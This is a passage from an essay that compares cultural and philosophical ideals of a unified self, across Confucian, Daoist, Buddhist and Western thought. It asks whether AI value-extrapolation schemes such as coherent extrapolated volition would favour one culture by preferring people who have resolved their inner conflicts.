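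Balinese parents called their first four children "first-born" to "fourth-born", then started again at "first-born" with the fifth. Geertz took such customs to mean that the Balinese saw people as temporary occupants of permanent roles. In the Moroccan town of Sefrou, a man's name depended on who was speaking. One man was a Sefroui to his workmates in Fez and a Yazghi to most people in Sefrou, while people closer to him by descent used the names of smaller and smaller branches of his tribe.

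The Moroccan names resemble differences between roles, and the Balinese ones are more about whether each person is unique. Only the Javanese example bears much on the will, and the widower's will seems to have been undivided. He felt grief, wanted calm and had no apparent doubt about which to side with. By Frankfurt's standard he was wholehearted, though a Westerner who values sincerity might dislike his smile.

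Geertz was also describing what Westerners believe a person is, not what they think a person should become. People who believed everyone was already whole would have little reason to recommend becoming whole.

### Descriptions tied to situations

Shweder and Bourne (1984), in *Does the Concept of the Person Vary Cross-Culturally?*, compared how people in Chicago and in Orissa, in eastern India, described people they knew. An American might say that a woman was friendly, while an Indian might say that she brought cakes to the family on festival days. Shweder and Bourne concluded that Americans thought of a person as an individual who could exist apart from her roles, and that Indians did not.

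In *Is the Western Conception of the Self "Peculiar" within the Context of the World Cultures?* (1993), the anthropologist Melford Spiro thought the samples and instructions might explain the result. The 17 Americans were counselling psychologists, nursery-school teachers and members of a college fraternity, and each described others in the same group. The 70 Indians described friends, neighbours or workmates, whom they probably met in more varied settings. The researchers asked the Americans only about personality but the Indians about behaviour as well, so the Indians would be expected to mention behaviour more.

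Noricks and colleagues later repeated the American half of the study with 83 randomly chosen people in Chico, California, and included behaviour in the question. The table compares the older people in that sample with the original two groups, using the percentages Spiro reports.

| Descriptions | Chicago | Chico, older participants | Orissa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free of context | 71.7% | 56.8% | 50.4% |
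| Abstract | 74.6% | 42.6% | 35.2% |

The older Californians were closer to the Indians than to the Chicagoans. The Chico sample as a whole still fell between the Indian and Chicago samples. A cultural difference may therefore remain, but it is probably smaller than the original study suggested.

Even a large difference would not show that Indians saw people as less consistent. If a woman has brought cakes to every festival for thirty years, a description that mentions the cakes is evidence of her consistency. The participants were also describing other people, and someone could describe her neighbour by what he does for his mother while still thinking of herself as shy, stubborn and much the same everywhere.

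### Cultural ideas and private experience

Spiro mainly objected that anthropologists had studied a culture's official idea of the person and assumed that people experienced themselves that way. He had made the same assumption before going to Burma. He had read that Theravada Buddhists deny that a lasting self exists, and he planned to study how this belief affected their economic and political life. But the villagers he lived with believed in a lasting self and felt that they had one. They hoped for a better rebirth, and they asked why they should earn merit if somebody else would enjoy the rebirth.

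For Bali, Spiro relied on the anthropologist Unni Wikan, who had interviewed people about their feelings. After a visitor left, one teacher asked Wikan whether she had noticed how bright the teacher's face looked. The teacher had been angry but was afraid of what the visitor might do to her if she showed it. According to Wikan, Balinese people are very interested in what particular individuals feel behind their manners, because they fear that an offended acquaintance may turn to sorcery.

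An example from Japan is closer to Naomi's conflict. Eiko Tada studied a northern village where women usually said they did things for their households or their children. Tada found that they often had reasons of their own, and that many felt torn between what they wanted and what they had to do. Some dealt with the conflict by persuading themselves that they were acting for the family. These women were divided despite an ideal of fitting in with others.

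Spiro was sympathetic to psychoanalysis and thought that a self without inner conflict was "simply not credible", so he may have been quick to see conflict behind good manners. But his evidence from Burma doesn't depend on that outlook. He also pointed out that anthropologists had studied ideas of the self in too few societies to know which were peculiar. Geertz himself had found that the Javanese, Balinese and Moroccan ideas differed from one another as dramatically as from the Western one, so it is odd to group them together as non-Western.

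However, Spiro's argument does not settle whether cultures have different ideals. People in Chicago and Bali could be equally divided within themselves and still disagree about whether that is a fault.

### Feeling whole

Perhaps nobody is as unified as they feel. In *The Illusion of Wholeness*, Ewing (1990) used conversations with a Pakistani woman to argue that people everywhere shift between inconsistent versions of themselves and feel whole throughout. The woman spoke as an obedient daughter at one moment and as an assertive student at another, without noticing the change. On this view, Westerners and Pakistanis both feel unified because each version of themselves fits the conversation they are having.

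Sökefeld (1999), in *Debating Self, Identity, and Culture in Anthropology*, objected that such shifts are easy when talking to an anthropologist. If the woman had made them in front of her parents, they might have pointed out the contradiction. Sökefeld had seen what can happen when two loyalties conflict in practice in Gilgit, a town in northern Pakistan where Shiites and Sunnis had been fighting on and off for almost twenty years.

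A respected Shiite whom Sökefeld calls Ali Hassan had Sunni relatives, and in January 1993 one of their granddaughters was getting married. Most people in the town would have stayed away. Ali Hassan felt he had to go, but he could not eat the wedding meal, because sharing meat with the other sect had become a sign of disloyalty to his own. He arrived in the morning, before the food could be ready, and brought a Shiite leader who soon said he had a meeting to attend. They left together while the hosts begged them to stay. The next day Ali Hassan insisted that religion had nothing to do with their leaving and that he would gladly have stayed and eaten soup.

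Sökefeld concluded that a person needs some sense of being one self to manage several identities. Ali Hassan seems to have known exactly which identities he was managing, at least at the time. He may even have been wholehearted, if he wanted to stay as loyal to both sides as he could. His tidy explanation afterwards fits Ewing's theory better, since it left out the conflict he had handled so carefully. Neither study can show that everyone feels whole, but together they make it doubtful that only Westerners want to make sense of themselves as one person.

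### Sincerity in the Confucian classics

The *Great Learning* and the *Zhongyong*, or *Doctrine of the Mean*, are short Confucian guides to becoming a good person. In *The Great Learning and The Doctrine of the Mean* (2016), Robert Eno dates them to some time after the Qin dynasty united China in 221 BCE. Boys from wealthy, ambitious families memorised them for centuries, and from the fourteenth century they were among the books on which the state based its civil service examinations. The Zhongyong thinking that psychologists now measure is named after the second text, but the text's ideal of *cheng* is a different concept. Translators usually render *cheng* as "sincerity" or "integrity", because it means being genuine all the way through as well as meaning what one says.

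In the *Great Learning*, making one's thoughts sincere means not deceiving oneself. A good person should love what is good as she loves a beautiful sight and hate what is bad as she hates a foul smell, without having to talk herself into it. The text contrasts her with a petty man who does wrong when he is alone and hides it as soon as a better man appears. A good person is therefore watchful over herself in private.

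This kind of unity requires a person's inclinations to match the values she professes, which is more than Frankfurt requires. On his account, an ex-smoker can be wholehearted and still crave cigarettes. If she hated smoking as she hates a foul smell, she would hardly be tempted.

The same text allows people to behave differently in different roles. It praises King Wen, an ancient model ruler, for being benevolent as a ruler, reverent as a minister, devoted as a son, kind as a father and trustworthy with his people. He might have scored low on a psychologist's measure of consistency across roles, but the Confucian writers evidently saw no conflict between this and an undivided heart. Naomi could be quiet with her parents and loud with her friends and still pass their test, as long as she meant what she did with both.

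In the *Zhongyong*, sincerity is the way of Heaven, and becoming sincere is the way of human beings. A sage does what is right without effort, while everyone else has to choose the good and hold on to it. People still feel joy, anger and sorrow, but they try to feel each at the right time and to the right degree. Someone who chooses the good and holds on to it resembles Frankfurt's wholehearted person, while the sage has gone further because he has nothing left to resist.

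This unity also extends beyond the individual. A person who is completely sincere can fulfil her own nature and then help other people and things to fulfil theirs. *Sincerity (cheng) as a civic and political virtue in classical confucian philosophy* (Rogacz, 2022) treats sincerity in the *Great Learning* and in the philosopher Xunzi as a public virtue as well as a private one. *The Diagram of the Great Learning*, one of ten diagrams that the Korean scholar Yi T'oegye presented to his king in 1568, has the same sequence: a person makes her intentions sincere, then puts her family in order, then the state, and finally brings peace to the world.

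### Zhu Xi on half-willed goodness

Zhu Xi, the twelfth-century philosopher whose commentaries became standard for the civil service examinations, worried about people who want to be good, but not wholeheartedly. In a conversation recorded by his students, he said that if nine parts of a person love good and hate evil and one part does not, he is deceiving himself. According to *Self-deception, Sincerity, and Zhu Xi's Last Word* (2015), Zhu was still revising his account of self-deception on his deathbed. In the final version, a self-deceiver tacitly leaves room for thoughts that go against his own ethical beliefs.

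This is the closest of the Confucian ideas to wholeheartedness. Suppose a man has given up drinking but keeps a bottle in the cupboard for guests, and never asks himself whether he invites them as an excuse to drink. Frankfurt would say that he has not fully sided against his desire to drink, and Zhu would say that he has left room for it. A man who had the same craving but left no room for it would be better off on both accounts, though Zhu would not yet call him a sage.

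Frankfurt and Zhu would disagree about how a person should check herself. In Frankfurt's comparison with arithmetic, she can stop checking once she is confident. Zhu thought that uncritical trust in oneself was one of the main causes of self-deception, so for him her confidence might be contributing to it. He held that thoughts can't become sincere on their own, and that a person has to test them against something outside herself, above all the classics.

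Zhu also thought that knowledge could be too shallow to move people. *On Self-Deception from the Perspective of Zhu Xi's Moral Psychology* distinguishes self-deception that comes from ignorance, self-deception that comes from superficial knowledge, and self-deception that may occur even when someone has genuine knowledge. The philosopher Cheng Yi, whom Zhu followed closely, had illustrated genuine knowledge with a story about a farmer. Everyone knows that tigers are dangerous, but when people heard that one was attacking the neighbours, only the farmer turned pale, because a tiger had once mauled him.

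Zhu and Frankfurt differ most deeply over where unity comes from. Zhu believed that everyone is born with a good nature, which selfish desires cover as dust covers a mirror, and that people become whole by clearing those desires away. Frankfurt thought people become whole through whatever they come to care about, so even a contented torturer could be whole. On Zhu's view, selfish desires would still heavily cover the torturer's good nature.

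### Mencius and the two roots

Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, complained that Yi Zhi was divided, with two roots where Heaven gives each thing one. Yi Zhi belonged to the Mohists, a rival school who taught that people should care for everyone equally and bury the dead cheaply. Yet he had given his own parents a lavish burial. He defended himself by saying that people should love everyone without distinction but begin with their parents. Mencius asked whether he really believed that a man loves his neighbour's baby as much as his brother's.

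Commentators disagree about what the roots are. Zhu Xi held that each person has one root because each comes from one pair of parents. In his view, Yi Zhi ignored this when he treated his parents as equal to strangers. In a 1980 address, *Two Roots or One?*, the American philosopher David Nivison said that Yi Zhi was taking moral guidance from two sources, his heart and a doctrine.

On Nivison's reading, Mencius and Frankfurt had a similar concern. Yi Zhi professes a doctrine, but his love for his parents moves him to act against it, so it is unclear which he stands behind. Frankfurt could let him resolve the conflict either by giving up the doctrine or by coming to care less about his parents. Mencius would not have accepted the second solution. He described people in ancient times who left their dead parents in ditches, came back to find foxes eating the bodies, and broke into a sweat.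 He said they fetched baskets and spades because of what they felt in their hearts, not because anyone was watching. If that feeling is the root, a person who gets rid of it loses the only thing that could make her whole.

### The Zhuangzi on letting go

The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist collection written by several people from about the fourth century BCE, contains some of the best arguments against the ideal of a unified self. In one passage, the author lists the parts of the body, asks which of them is in charge, and wonders whether they take turns as ruler and servant. The author seems content to leave open whether there is a true ruler.

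In the same chapter, a keeper offers his monkeys three nuts in the morning and four in the evening. They are furious, so he offers four in the morning and three in the evening, and they are delighted. The keeper can give way because he has no fixed opinion about which arrangement is right. The chapter calls this "walking two roads". Xunzi, writing in the following century, warned that a traveller who tries to take both branches of a fork arrives nowhere. Educated readers in ancient China could therefore find both pieces of advice in their own tradition.

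On this view, a person should let go of the habit of dividing the world into right and wrong and then defending her side. Naomi would stop asking whether she was really a devoted daughter or an independent woman. She might sit with her father today and answer the employer's letter tomorrow, without thinking that either act decides what kind of person she is. She would no longer be ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense, but she would not be wholehearted either, because caring about something, in his sense, involves holding on to it, and the *Zhuangzi* encourages people to hold on less tightly.

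Even so, the collection praises an undivided will. In one story, a hunchback catches cicadas on the end of a sticky pole as easily as if he were picking them up by hand. He says he notices nothing except cicada wings, and Confucius, who appears as a character, admires him for keeping his will undivided. But this is a unity of attention, which lasts as long as the task does and doesn't require the hunchback to have decided what sort of person he wants to be.

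### Buddhist denials of a lasting self

Buddhists who deny a lasting self claim that feelings, perceptions and thoughts exist, each giving rise to others, but that no permanent owner exists behind them. This doesn't contradict Frankfurt, whose theory needs only desires and desires about desires. A stream of thoughts with no permanent owner could be divided at one time and undivided at another.

The conflict with Frankfurt comes from how Buddhists apply the claim. In an early discourse, the Buddha teaches monks to regard every feeling and thought with the words "This is not mine, this I am not, this is not my self." Frankfurt thought a person becomes whole by making some desires fully her own, but the monk is learning not to treat any desire as his own. If Naomi followed this practice, she would watch both her wish to stay and her wish to leave as things that come and go.

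Yet Buddhist teachers trained monks to fix their attention on a single object, and they counted doubt among the five hindrances to meditation. A monk who never wavers in wanting to be free of craving may well be wholehearted about that aim. Most Buddhists, like the Burmese villagers whom Spiro knew, are not monks, and a doctrine can be central to a religion without describing how its followers think of themselves.

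### Western writers who welcome inconsistency

Spiro noticed that the Scottish philosopher David Hume had denied a lasting self in much the same way, finding only perceptions in constant movement. Many other Western writers have doubted the unity of the self, and some seem to have enjoyed it. In a 1580 essay on the inconsistency of our actions, Michel de Montaigne wrote that he could find every contradiction in himself. He was shy and insolent, talkative and silent, clever and stupid, depending on how he looked at himself.

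In the same essay, Montaigne called a steady course of life the chief aim of wisdom, and thought that barely a dozen men in all antiquity had kept to one. But in a later essay he wrote that if he had his life again, he would live it as he had. He was contradictory and changeable, and largely satisfied with being so, which makes him a good example of someone wholehearted without a consistent view of himself.

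The American poet Walt Whitman accepted his contradictions cheerfully. "Do I contradict myself? Very well then I contradict myself", he wrote in the poem later called *Song of Myself* (1855), adding that he contained multitudes. He shows no sign of being torn, and he endorses everything he finds in himself and much of what he finds in other people.

His older contemporary Ralph Waldo Emerson defended inconsistency in *Self-Reliance* (1841), writing that "a foolish consistency is the hobgoblin of little minds". Emerson thought that people who are afraid to contradict what they said yesterday are really afraid of disappointing other people's expectations. He wanted them to say what they think today as firmly as they can, and to do the same tomorrow. This is an individualist's case against consistency, and it may help to explain why the survey of 55 cultural groups found no significant link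 between individualism and consistency.

In 1890, the psychologist and philosopher William James wrote that a man has as many social selves as there are groups of people whose opinion he cares about, and he did not consider this a disorder. But he thought conflicting ambitions did require a choice. He said that he would have liked to be a great athlete, a wit, a lady-killer, a philanthropist and a saint, as well as a philosopher, but that the philosopher and the lady-killer could not share one body. He concluded that a person had to choose one self and stake everything on it.

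These writers accepted contradictory self-views, different selves in different company, or changes of mind from one day to the next, but none praised a will divided over what to stand behind. Marino, Gunnarsson and Lugones, writing much more recently, came closer to doing so. Sökefeld observes that Western scholars had by then largely given up the older belief that a healthy identity is single, and were describing selves as multiple, fluid or fragmented. Anyone who calls the unified self Western is therefore relying on only some Western thinkers.

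### What is culturally specific?

The general ideal of unity is too widespread to be specifically Western. A few written traditions are enough to show that, but they can't show that the ideal is universal. The writers were mostly educated men, and Burmese villagers were among the people who ignored what such men wrote. The *Great Learning* also doesn't cast doubt on psychologists' finding that Chinese students describe themselves in somewhat more contradictory ways than Americans do, since that finding concerns traits rather than the will.

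The kind of unity varies more. On Frankfurt's account, even a wicked person can be unified. Zhu Xi and Mencius would have rejected this, but so would many Western philosophers. Plato thought that only a just person becomes unified, and that a tyrant is at war with himself. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard argued in 1847 that to will one thing a person must will the good, since anything else will eventually pull her in several directions. The idea that a person can be unified whatever she wants is therefore recent and disputed even in the West.

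People also want unity for different reasons. Frankfurt valued it because it makes a person's choices fully her own. The Confucians wanted good sons, good fathers and a well-governed state, and thought none of these was possible without sincerity. Buddhist monks steadied their minds to escape suffering. These reasons can lead to different judgements of the same person. If Naomi took the job abroad and never doubted her choice, Frankfurt might say she had made up her mind. Mencius would not be satisfied by her peace of mind and would ask what had happened to her feeling for her father.

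## Would a preference for wholehearted people favour one culture?

A preference for wholehearted people might favour one culture, but Yudkowsky never names wholeheartedness as a standard in his 2004 text on CEV. He does want wishes that agree with one another, and at one point he gives muddled wishes less weight, so a designer who followed him could treat a divided person as unfinished. Whether that would favour one culture depends on how the designer handles conflicts like Naomi's, and on whether people in different cultures want them handled differently.

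### How CEV treats a divided person

Yudkowsky explains the clause about being "more the people we wished we were" with another story about Fred, who has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. A machine that can read Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition.

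Fred has already sided against his hatred, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict has sided against his desire for the drug, so the machine only has to follow the side Fred took. Naomi is torn between two ideals and has not taken a side for the machine to follow.

Yudkowsky saw that some people would be undecided in this way. He used "spread" for cases where nobody can predict what an extrapolated person would want, and warned that uncertainty about what kind of person to be could affect millions of other decisions. The wish to be better sometimes reduces spread. For example, a man who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. Yudkowsky called self-contradiction "muddle", as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Naomi is muddled if she would regret both leaving and staying.

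Yudkowsky first wrote that agreement among extrapolated wishes should count for more when people back it with strong emotions or a settled philosophy, and that opposition should count for less when it is muddled. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might then counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Later in the same text, he decided instead that these rules belonged to one kind of future that people might choose, and that the starting procedure should include them only if they did not make that procedure harder to improve.

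Yudkowsky wanted the machine to leave options open where people's wishes diverge and wait for them to decide. If there was too much spread and muddle, it should call a programmer or shut down safely, because he considered forcing a confident answer "a huge no-no".

He also hoped CEV would set a few general background rules rather than optimise every life, so it might never settle Naomi's case. One existing rule he disliked is that people grow old, weak and sick. A machine that changed this rule might cure Naomi's father, and she could then take the job with an easier mind, though she would still have to decide whether family always comes first.

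### Where a preference for resolution could enter

A designer could introduce wholeheartedness when describing the person someone wishes to be. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, replaces the wished-for self with perfect self-knowledge and better self-control, but does not specify which parts of a person should control which others. With more self-control, Naomi's devotion could suppress her ambition, or her ambition could suppress her guilt. If the designer assumes that anyone with enough self-control would have resolved such conflicts, the designer has made wholeheartedness part of the ideal without arguing for it.

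Ideal-advisor theories in philosophy similarly hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. Connie Rosati criticised these theories in 1995. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, Rosati thought a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, whereas her advisor might care about other things. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want her to. Naomi might likewise feel little loyalty to an ideal self who had stopped minding about her father.

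Rosati also objected that such theories identify a person with her present motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting a person's ideals among her motives. This works well for Fred, who has one ideal and a hatred that opposes it, but Naomi has two opposing ideals, which still conflict when both are counted.

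The way an AI combines a person's preferences could also favour resolving conflicts between them. The Future of Life Institute (2019) summarises a method by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI learns a person's partial preferences and combines them into an "adequate" utility function. A partial preference compares two situations in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. A utility function assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the method as putting preferences about preferences above the rest and working from the top down. But Armstrong did not let these higher preferences win automatically, so someone's vague wish to live by a formal standard need not override her strong love for a particular person.

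Armstrong's basic method is to add up the weighted preferences. For preferences about what kind of person to be, he also considered a softened minimum, in which the least satisfied preference counts most. The choice between these methods could decide Naomi's future. The scores in this table are invented.

| Naomi's life | As a devoted daughter | As an independent woman | Sum | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
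| Stays with her parents | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Takes the job abroad | 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Spends half of each year in each place | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Adding the scores favours the life abroad, in which Naomi almost completely fails one of her ideals. Using only the lower score favours dividing her year, so that she half fails both. Neither method accounts for whether she wants to live by one ideal or two. Armstrong hoped that such details would not matter much as long as the result avoided disaster, and none of these three lives is a disaster. But a designer who chooses how to combine the scores is still choosing an extrapolation norm, a standard for which idealised version of a person counts as better.

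*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests a vote instead. An AI would simulate many versions of Naomi, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade in a parliament. The proposal responds to the philosopher David Sobel's objection that a person's idealised selves at different times may disagree, with no obvious way to choose among them. If 55 of 100 Naomis wanted to stay, a majority vote would keep her at home, while trading might get her the divided year. One commenter asked why voting should settle conflicts within a person when people don't accept it as the final answer to conflicts between people.

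The demand for a definite output is a third way this preference could enter. Another commenter, defending CEV, wrote that any rational agent needs a coherent utility function. Human beings don't have one, as Yudkowsky told a mailing list in June 2004, so somebody has to construct it. Armstrong wanted a utility function mainly because it is more likely to stay the same when an AI modifies itself. This is an engineering reason, and it doesn't imply that wholehearted people are better than divided ones.

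It also concerns the machine's goals rather than Naomi's. An AI could have perfectly consistent goals, including letting her stay torn for as long as she likes. It can produce a definite output without making anyone undivided, as long as "leave this open" is one of the possible outputs.

The AI could still describe her wrongly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. Suppose Naomi ranks neither life above the other, and the AI records this as a tie, with 50 points each. If the employer then offers her an extra £100 a year, the job scores slightly more than 50, and an AI relying on these scores would resolve her conflict in favour of the job. But Naomi would be as torn as before, so the tie described her poorly.

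### The charge of cultural imposition

Nobody seems to have published the charge against such procedures in quite this form, so the following version is a reconstruction.

1. The procedure counts a person who has resolved her conflicts as better than one who hasn't.
2. Cultures differ in how much they value such resolution.
3. This difference is not a mistake that more knowledge would remove.
4. Therefore, the procedure imposes one culture's ideal on everybody else.

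The first premise is true of some proposals. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) explicitly aims for "inner coherence", where the different layers of a person's preferences support one another. Its example is someone who works to support a family but works so much that family life suffers. An AI would add up the conflict over time, perhaps giving less weight to distant conflict, and compare the total with a tolerance level.

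Whoever sets the tolerance and the discount on distant conflict decides how long a person may remain divided. Suppose Naomi's conflict adds one point a month to her total, and each month counts for 90 per cent as much as the month before. However long she stays torn, the total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 points. A tolerance of 12 would therefore let her stay torn for life, but a tolerance of 8 would not. If distant conflict counts in full, which the proposal also allows, a lasting conflict eventually exceeds any fixed tolerance. Naomi's conflict might not count at all, however, since her two ideals arguably belong to the same layer.

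Yudkowsky's demoted rules would also have favoured resolved people by giving them more influence. Suppose two communities of 100 people want opposite laws. Everyone leans equally strongly towards their own side, but 20 people in the first community are muddled and 50 in the second are. If a muddled wish counts for half, the first community wins by 90 votes to 75, even though nobody has told the second to make up its mind.

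It is fair for conflicted people to lose some influence. If Naomi half wants a law and half opposes it, the two cancel out, and she has no grounds for complaint. But it is unfair to discount whatever preference remains after the cancelling. Yudkowsky strongly disliked a suggestion to weight people's wishes by their wisdom and kindness, because it seemed to him like disenfranchisement. The same objection applies to weighting wishes by how settled people are.

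The second premise lacks direct evidence. The Dialectical Self Scale measures how people see themselves, and the experiments with hotel rooms and CDs involved small choices. Confucian scholars prized an undivided heart, so a simple contrast between East and West is inadequate. To test the premise, researchers would have to describe a conflict like Naomi's to people in many countries and ask whether they would want to be rid of it, even at the cost of one of the ideals. If the answers were the same everywhere, the charge of favouring one culture would fail, but a procedure that resolved everyone's conflicts would still override the wishes of people who wanted to keep theirs.

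Some disagreement about resolution probably rests on mistakes, contrary to the third premise. If Ken wants to be rid of his conflicts only because he thinks torn people can't act, he might change his mind on learning that they can. But two people could agree about all the facts and still disagree about whether a life with two opposed ideals is rich or unfinished.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) gives a general reason to expect this. He examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. People are often drawn to this view because they doubt that facts alone can determine what anyone should want. If they are right, knowing every fact won't settle how Naomi should weigh her ideals. Her conclusion might also depend on which novel she read first or whom she met, and no fact makes one order of events the correct one.

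Rosati doubted that a fully informed advisor was possible. In Norlin's summary, choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness means choosing what sort of person to be. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to be so adaptable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. He suggests that full information could instead mean everything the person herself is capable of knowing. This is a sensible repair, but it leaves the person's outlook in place, including whatever her culture taught her about being undivided.

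In slides for a talk on "generalised" models, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences are strong but underdefined. Such a man could be wholehearted about all three loyalties while Yugoslavia lasted, but he might have had to choose between them after it broke up in the early 1990s. An AI that extrapolated his wishes in 1985 might have predicted his choice, but it would have been wrong to say that he had already made it.

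The conclusion also assumes that the AI acts on its view of which self is better. But Arbital advises that CEV should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Nearly everybody wants it to stop everyone from being destroyed, so it should do that, but it should leave people to choose their own pizza toppings. A commenter on *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* points out that people's ideas of who they wish they were diverge widely, so agreement becomes harder as the AI extrapolates further. If cultures really disagree about wholeheartedness, CEV should leave that choice to people.

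The risk is greater if designers settle the question before the machine consults anyone. Yudkowsky admitted that different starting procedures might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. Carlsmith makes the related point that a process that changes an individual's values can easily leave her approving of the process. If an AI made Naomi wholehearted, she would probably thank it, but her thanks would be poor evidence that it had been right to do so.

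Several recent writers avoid the problem by not looking for one coherent answer. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, with pluralism above it. Neither proposal requires Naomi to make up her mind. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that all humanity shares a hidden goal, and holds that people instead have the detailed, particular morality of their own culture. This view protects cultures from having another culture's morality imposed on them, but it may not protect a person who disagrees with her own culture.

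### Two groups of 100 people

In this invented example, two groups of 100 people each face Naomi's conflict between caring for their parents and leaving. In the first group, 60 people want the conflict resolved and 40 would rather live with it. In the second, the numbers are reversed. The table shows how many people's wishes each rule overrides.

| Rule | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
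| Always resolve the conflict | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Follow each person's own wish about the conflict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report the conflict and leave it standing | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Follow the majority in each group | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Always resolving the conflict favours the first group, since it overrides 20 more people in the second. But it also overrides 40 people in the first group, whose ideal it supposedly expresses. If both groups had been split evenly, it would have favoured neither and still overridden 100 people, so most of the harm doesn't depend on the cultural difference.

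Leaving every conflict standing overrides just as many people and favours the second group by the same margin, so it isn't neutral. The fourth rule treats the groups equally, and a designer who wanted to respect cultures might choose it. It would still override 80 people because they live among others who disagree with them.

An AI may also have to act. Suppose everyone in both groups has an AI that handles their letters, and an employer abroad wants an answer by Friday.

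An AI that always resolves a conflict between a person's ideals has to decide which ideal the person really stands behind, and then accept or decline. To decide, it needs a further method, such as adding scores or taking the lower one. When the ideals are closely matched, the result depends on which method it uses.

An AI that reports the conflict without resolving it favours, in practice, whatever happens when nobody acts. It tells Naomi she is torn, which she already knows, and sends no letter. The offer lapses on Friday, and all 200 people stay with their parents. If they had already been living abroad and were deciding whether to come home, all 200 would have stayed abroad.

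An AI that follows each person's wish has more to do. For the 100 people who want a resolution, it could work out what home care would cost, or find someone willing to talk about having made the same choice. It should not just announce an answer, because people can want a conflict resolved without having decided how. The other 100 people still need a letter by Friday. For them, the AI could ask the employer for more time, look for an arrangement that partly serves both ideals, or ask each person what to do this time.

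Arbital's advice on helping two people who want different juice applies fairly well to one person with two ideals. The helper should look for a juice that both would like or, failing that, one that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. Naomi could agree to a coin toss without believing that the result showed who she was.

Someone who sends a letter that decides where she will live for now can still endorse both ideals afterwards. But choosing where to live isn't fully separate from choosing between the ideals, because ten years abroad may settle the second question for her. Even when an AI doesn't try to change a person's will, everything else it does still affects it.

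### Whose wish is it?

Following each person's wish scores best in the table, but culture partly shapes those wishes, just as it shapes the feelings people would like to have. The 60 people in the first group may want a resolution because they learned from school and novels to admire people who know their own minds. If so, an AI that followed their wishes would pass on their culture's ideal.

Carlsmith describes a woman who is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she knew that she only wanted to impress a friend. An AI could tell people where their wish to resolve an inner conflict came from and ask whether they still had it. Some would drop the wish, and others would keep it and be glad of their upbringing. The AI should do the same for people who would rather live with the conflict, since they learned that preference somewhere too. But every wish has a history, and the designer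 would need a standard for calling some influences distortions and others education. That standard probably has a cultural history too.

This objection shows that the rule isn't free of culture, but it gives no reason to prefer the alternatives. A designer who always resolves conflicts, or always leaves them, is also acting on a wish that some culture helped to form, but the wish is the designer's rather than Naomi's.

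A deeper objection is that asking Naomi what she wants done about her conflict may presuppose Frankfurt's picture of the self, in which a desire about her desires has authority over the desires themselves. Carlsmith asks why it should have that authority. If someone wants a colleague to suffer and also wants not to want this, most people would side with the second desire, but both are desires, and the second isn't obviously better just because it is about the first. He also asks why consistency should be a fixed requirement instead of one value among many. A reader of the *Zhuangzi* might refuse the question put to Naomi, because she sees no need for one desire to rule the others.

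Asking what Naomi would want if she were idealised doesn't help either, since she may be torn about that too. Carlsmith compares this with telling people who disagree about the best voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure. He concludes that people can consult any number of imaginary better selves but must finally create themselves by choosing, a view he likens to existentialism. This view may suit an independent woman better than a devoted daughter, who might think she already has a place in her family and only needs to take it up.

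The rule doesn't need most of Frankfurt's account if the AI treats Naomi's answer as permission. A patient who refuses an operation doesn't have to prove that her refusal comes from her true self, and her doctor doesn't need a theory of the will to respect it. Similarly, an AI could leave Naomi's ideals alone because she asked it to, without concluding that a divided life was best for her or that her wish about the conflict was more truly hers than either ideal.

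Permission doesn't help with people who have no single answer to give. Suppose ten people in each group are torn even about whether to stay torn, or have never thought about it and don't care to. The zero in the table then means only that the rule overrides nobody who has a clear wish. The AI still needs a default for the other 20 people. Yudkowsky wanted his machine to be cautious about acting and to heed objections readily, which suggests choosing whatever is easiest to undo. If Naomi took the job abroad, she could resign after a month, but she could not get back that month of her father's last year.
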